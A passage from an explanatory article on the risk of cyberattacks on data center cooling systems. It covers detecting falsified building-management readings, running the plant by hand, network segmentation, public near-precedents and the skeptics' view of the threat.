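Temperature sensors that do not report through the BMS protect against loss of view. Compute halls have an advantage over supermarkets here because servers measure their own temperature and report it to the people who run the computers. An intruder in the BMS could make the cooling screens show 22°C, but would need separate access to falsify the temperatures reported by thousands of servers.

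Server temperatures can help expose a false reading from the building management system (BMS) only if somebody compares the two. Facilities staff watch the cooling and IT staff watch the servers, often with different tools and in different rooms. An alert that fires when the servers are hot but the BMS reports a cool room would point to a broken sensor or an intruder, and it should go to people who can act on the cooling plant.

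Early detection saved the French blood service's stock, NPR reported, but a cold room of blood probably allows more time to respond than a hall of servers. The attack on one French supermarket went unnoticed for about five hours. In a compute hall, the servers would shut down and reveal the problem, so a warning is useful only if it comes before then.

### Locked out of the controls

If the BMS will not accept the owner's commands, staff can still run the plant from the panels on the machines, provided the panels have switches that work without the network. Staff in Tokyo did this under pressure. The time needed is proportional to the number of machines. If a hall has 40 air handlers and each takes two minutes, one technician needs 80 minutes and four need 20. If the stored cold water lasts only 8 minutes, even four technicians would finish too late, so they should start with the chillers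 and pumps.

Staff also need to be able to enter the building to restore cooling. Data Center Dynamics reported that AWS operators at Frankfurt would normally have restored it before any customer noticed, but could not enter because a fire suppression system had gone off. An intruder who controlled the doors or the fire system as well as the cooling might cause the same delay. A key that opens the plant room without the network is a cheap precaution.

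After the first hour, the difficulty is having enough staff to run the cooling by hand. Staff at the German KNX building switched the lights on and off at the circuit breakers for weeks, but a chiller plant needs continual adjustment as the weather and the load change.

### Using the cooling network to reach the servers

In Kurt's article, Brian Meyers of Trane said criminals might use chillers or other building equipment to reach other systems, though he called this uncommon. The main barrier is network segmentation in both directions, as it is for the engineering computers.

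Advisers to data centers disagree on how far to isolate the BMS. Meyers recommends physically isolating it and allowing only essential communication with other systems. In *OT security*, written for the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, O'Brien (2025) considers complete separation no longer practical. A data center's BMS often sends temperatures and equipment records to software on the IT network, and vendors want data for predicting failures. O'Brien advises passing all traffic through secure gateways that inspect it.

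Most of the data that managers need flows outward, so a gateway that lets readings out but no commands in would meet most of Meyers' concerns and most of O'Brien's needs. Remote maintenance still needs inbound access, and the flaw in the Tracer SC+ remote service is a reason to keep that access switched off between visits.

### Has anyone attacked data center cooling?

No confirmed attack on the cooling of a data center seems to be public as of early December 2026. Several cases come close.

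In 2019, Stephen Cobb of ESET found a university's data center cooling screen open on the internet. He wrote on WeLiveSecurity that he could identify the system's model, which had a lot of documentation online, and work out who owned it. He didn't report whether a visitor could have changed anything or only viewed the screen.

In 2021, researchers at the security company Phobos Group used a manufacturer's default login to get into cooling units made by a popular data center supplier, according to Marx (2025) in *Dateline Ashburn*. They wrote that a real intruder could have changed setpoint temperatures and alarms. This is the clearest public evidence that outsiders could get into some data center cooling equipment. The researchers did not test the effect on a compute hall, and the published summary does not name the sites.

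*An Invisible Attack Surface*, from the security company TrendAI, reports 6,300 exposed control devices within a kilometre of 1,063 American data centers. TrendAI found them with Shodan, which locates a device by its internet provider's records. Those records often give the middle of a city, and the 6,300 devices shared only 82 locations. TrendAI acknowledges that it cannot place any of them in a particular building, so they could all belong to neighboring offices. Only 16 carried the name of Vertiv or Liebert, which specialize in data center equipment.

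TrendAI also found exposed devices near 13.1% of the data centers permitted since 2021, compared with 4.9% of those from before 2010, and suggested that hurried construction might explain the difference. The percentages may instead reflect which data centers happen to be near the point where a provider registered its addresses.

*When Cyber Meets Concrete*, an article by the consulting firm BRG, describes a fictional attack in which an intruder steals a maintenance contractor's login, hides the real temperatures and shuts down a server room within 40 minutes. The article introduces this as a "case study-style scenario" and gives no name, place or date, but its subtitle refers to lessons from "a data center outage" and the text describes a "post-incident review". The scenario is not a precedent for a real attack, and its 40 minutes is not a measurement.

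The scenario is reasonable as a planning exercise. The fictional owner afterwards installs temperature sensors that the BMS does not control and limits contractors to approved, temporary access. BRG also notes that a three-hour outage would probably be too short for an insurance claim, and that ordinary property insurance pays for lost business only after physical damage. An attack that makes servers shut down safely could therefore leave the operator to cover the entire loss.

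Real attacks on data centers have taken other forms. Marx mentions a 2019 ransomware attack at a New York site of the data center company CyrusOne, which affected six customers. In March 2026, drones hit AWS data centers in the Middle East. Radio Farda's *چالش جدید مراکز داده و هوش مصنوعی؛ وقتی سرورها داغ می‌کنند* (roughly, "A new challenge for data centers and AI: when servers get hot") reported that a CyrusOne cooling failure near Chicago halted trading at the exchange operator CME in November 2025. The company described it as a cooling problem, and nothing public connects it with an intruder.

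An attack on a data center's cooling could be mistaken for an accident. In January 2024, members of a mailing list for North American network operators discussed a data center that had lost all its chillers. Lamar Owen thought this pointed to poor design, poor maintenance or a single point of failure, but said he would not rule out an attack if the chillers were on BACnet. Beecher (2024) replied in *"Hypothetical" Datacenter Overheating*, "Don't insinuate something like this without evidence."

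Beecher was right about the particular case, since nobody had produced any evidence, but Owen had a point about how hard it would be to tell. A BACnet controller may keep no record of who wrote a value, and staff in a hurry will reset controllers, as they did in Tokyo, which can erase any record. An operator who wants to know afterwards needs a log of the commands on the cooling network, stored elsewhere.

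### Is cooling the weak point?

Anthony Ferrante, head of cybersecurity at FTI Consulting and a former White House official, thinks data center owners neglect cooling, fire suppression and door controls. An attacker who compromised these systems "could essentially shut down all those computers", he said in Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026). Amir Preminger of Claroty called the risk to data centers "very real and very present", TechRadar reported. Both men work for companies that sell advice or products to protect against such attacks.

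O'Brien counted 88 published flaws in the products of four large suppliers of building and power controls between December 2024 and August 2025, up from 78 in the previous 12 months. He calls this a 13% increase, but the newer period is only nine months, so the monthly rate rose by about half. The number of published flaws is a poor measure of danger because a supplier that looks harder will find more. In the Uptime Institute's 2025 survey, operators most often named phishing as the main cause of their most damaging cyberattack, and O'Brien does not mention any attack that reached the cooling.

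The record supports the skeptics. In 2024, Ali Saidi of the chiller maker Daikin Applied acknowledged a "dearth of HVAC-specific examples" and cited a water treatment plant instead. The attacks on refrigeration have since provided examples of tampering with cooling, but none in a data center. An infrastructure lawyer told Radio Farda that data center outages are very rare and that most of the problems he hears about involve power, not cooling.

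Servers also slow down and then switch off when they get too hot, which removes the source of the heat. AWS described such shutdowns in both Tokyo and Frankfurt, although Tech Monitor headed its report on Tokyo "A Cooling Failure Cooks Hardware". If this protection works, an intruder in the cooling system can cause an outage but probably can't ruin a room of chips.

Automatic shutdown probably protects servers from damage, but it doesn't prevent disruption. Coinbase's customers could not trade, whether or not the servers survived. An AI training run would lose the work done since its last saved copy, and shutting down one hall can stop a job that spans several. Automatic shutdown also doesn't protect the chillers, and the Israeli plant lost its compressors.

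These precedents apply only partly to data centers. The field controllers and protocols are often the same, so a false command may work on a data center's chiller as readily as it did on a freezer. The accidents at AWS and Alibaba show what happens when cooling stops, whatever the cause. But the attackers' easy access does not carry over. Many of the French controllers were directly on the internet, while Claroty's survey found almost no data center cooling equipment exposed that way. Large data centers also usually have staff on site all night, which the supermarkets did not.

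The Lviv attack is probably a closer model than the supermarket cases, because the attackers had apparently been inside one company's network for months before they acted. Disrupting a data center's cooling would take patience and some knowledge of the particular plant, which rules out most criminals but not a government that wants to interrupt a rival's computing for a day.
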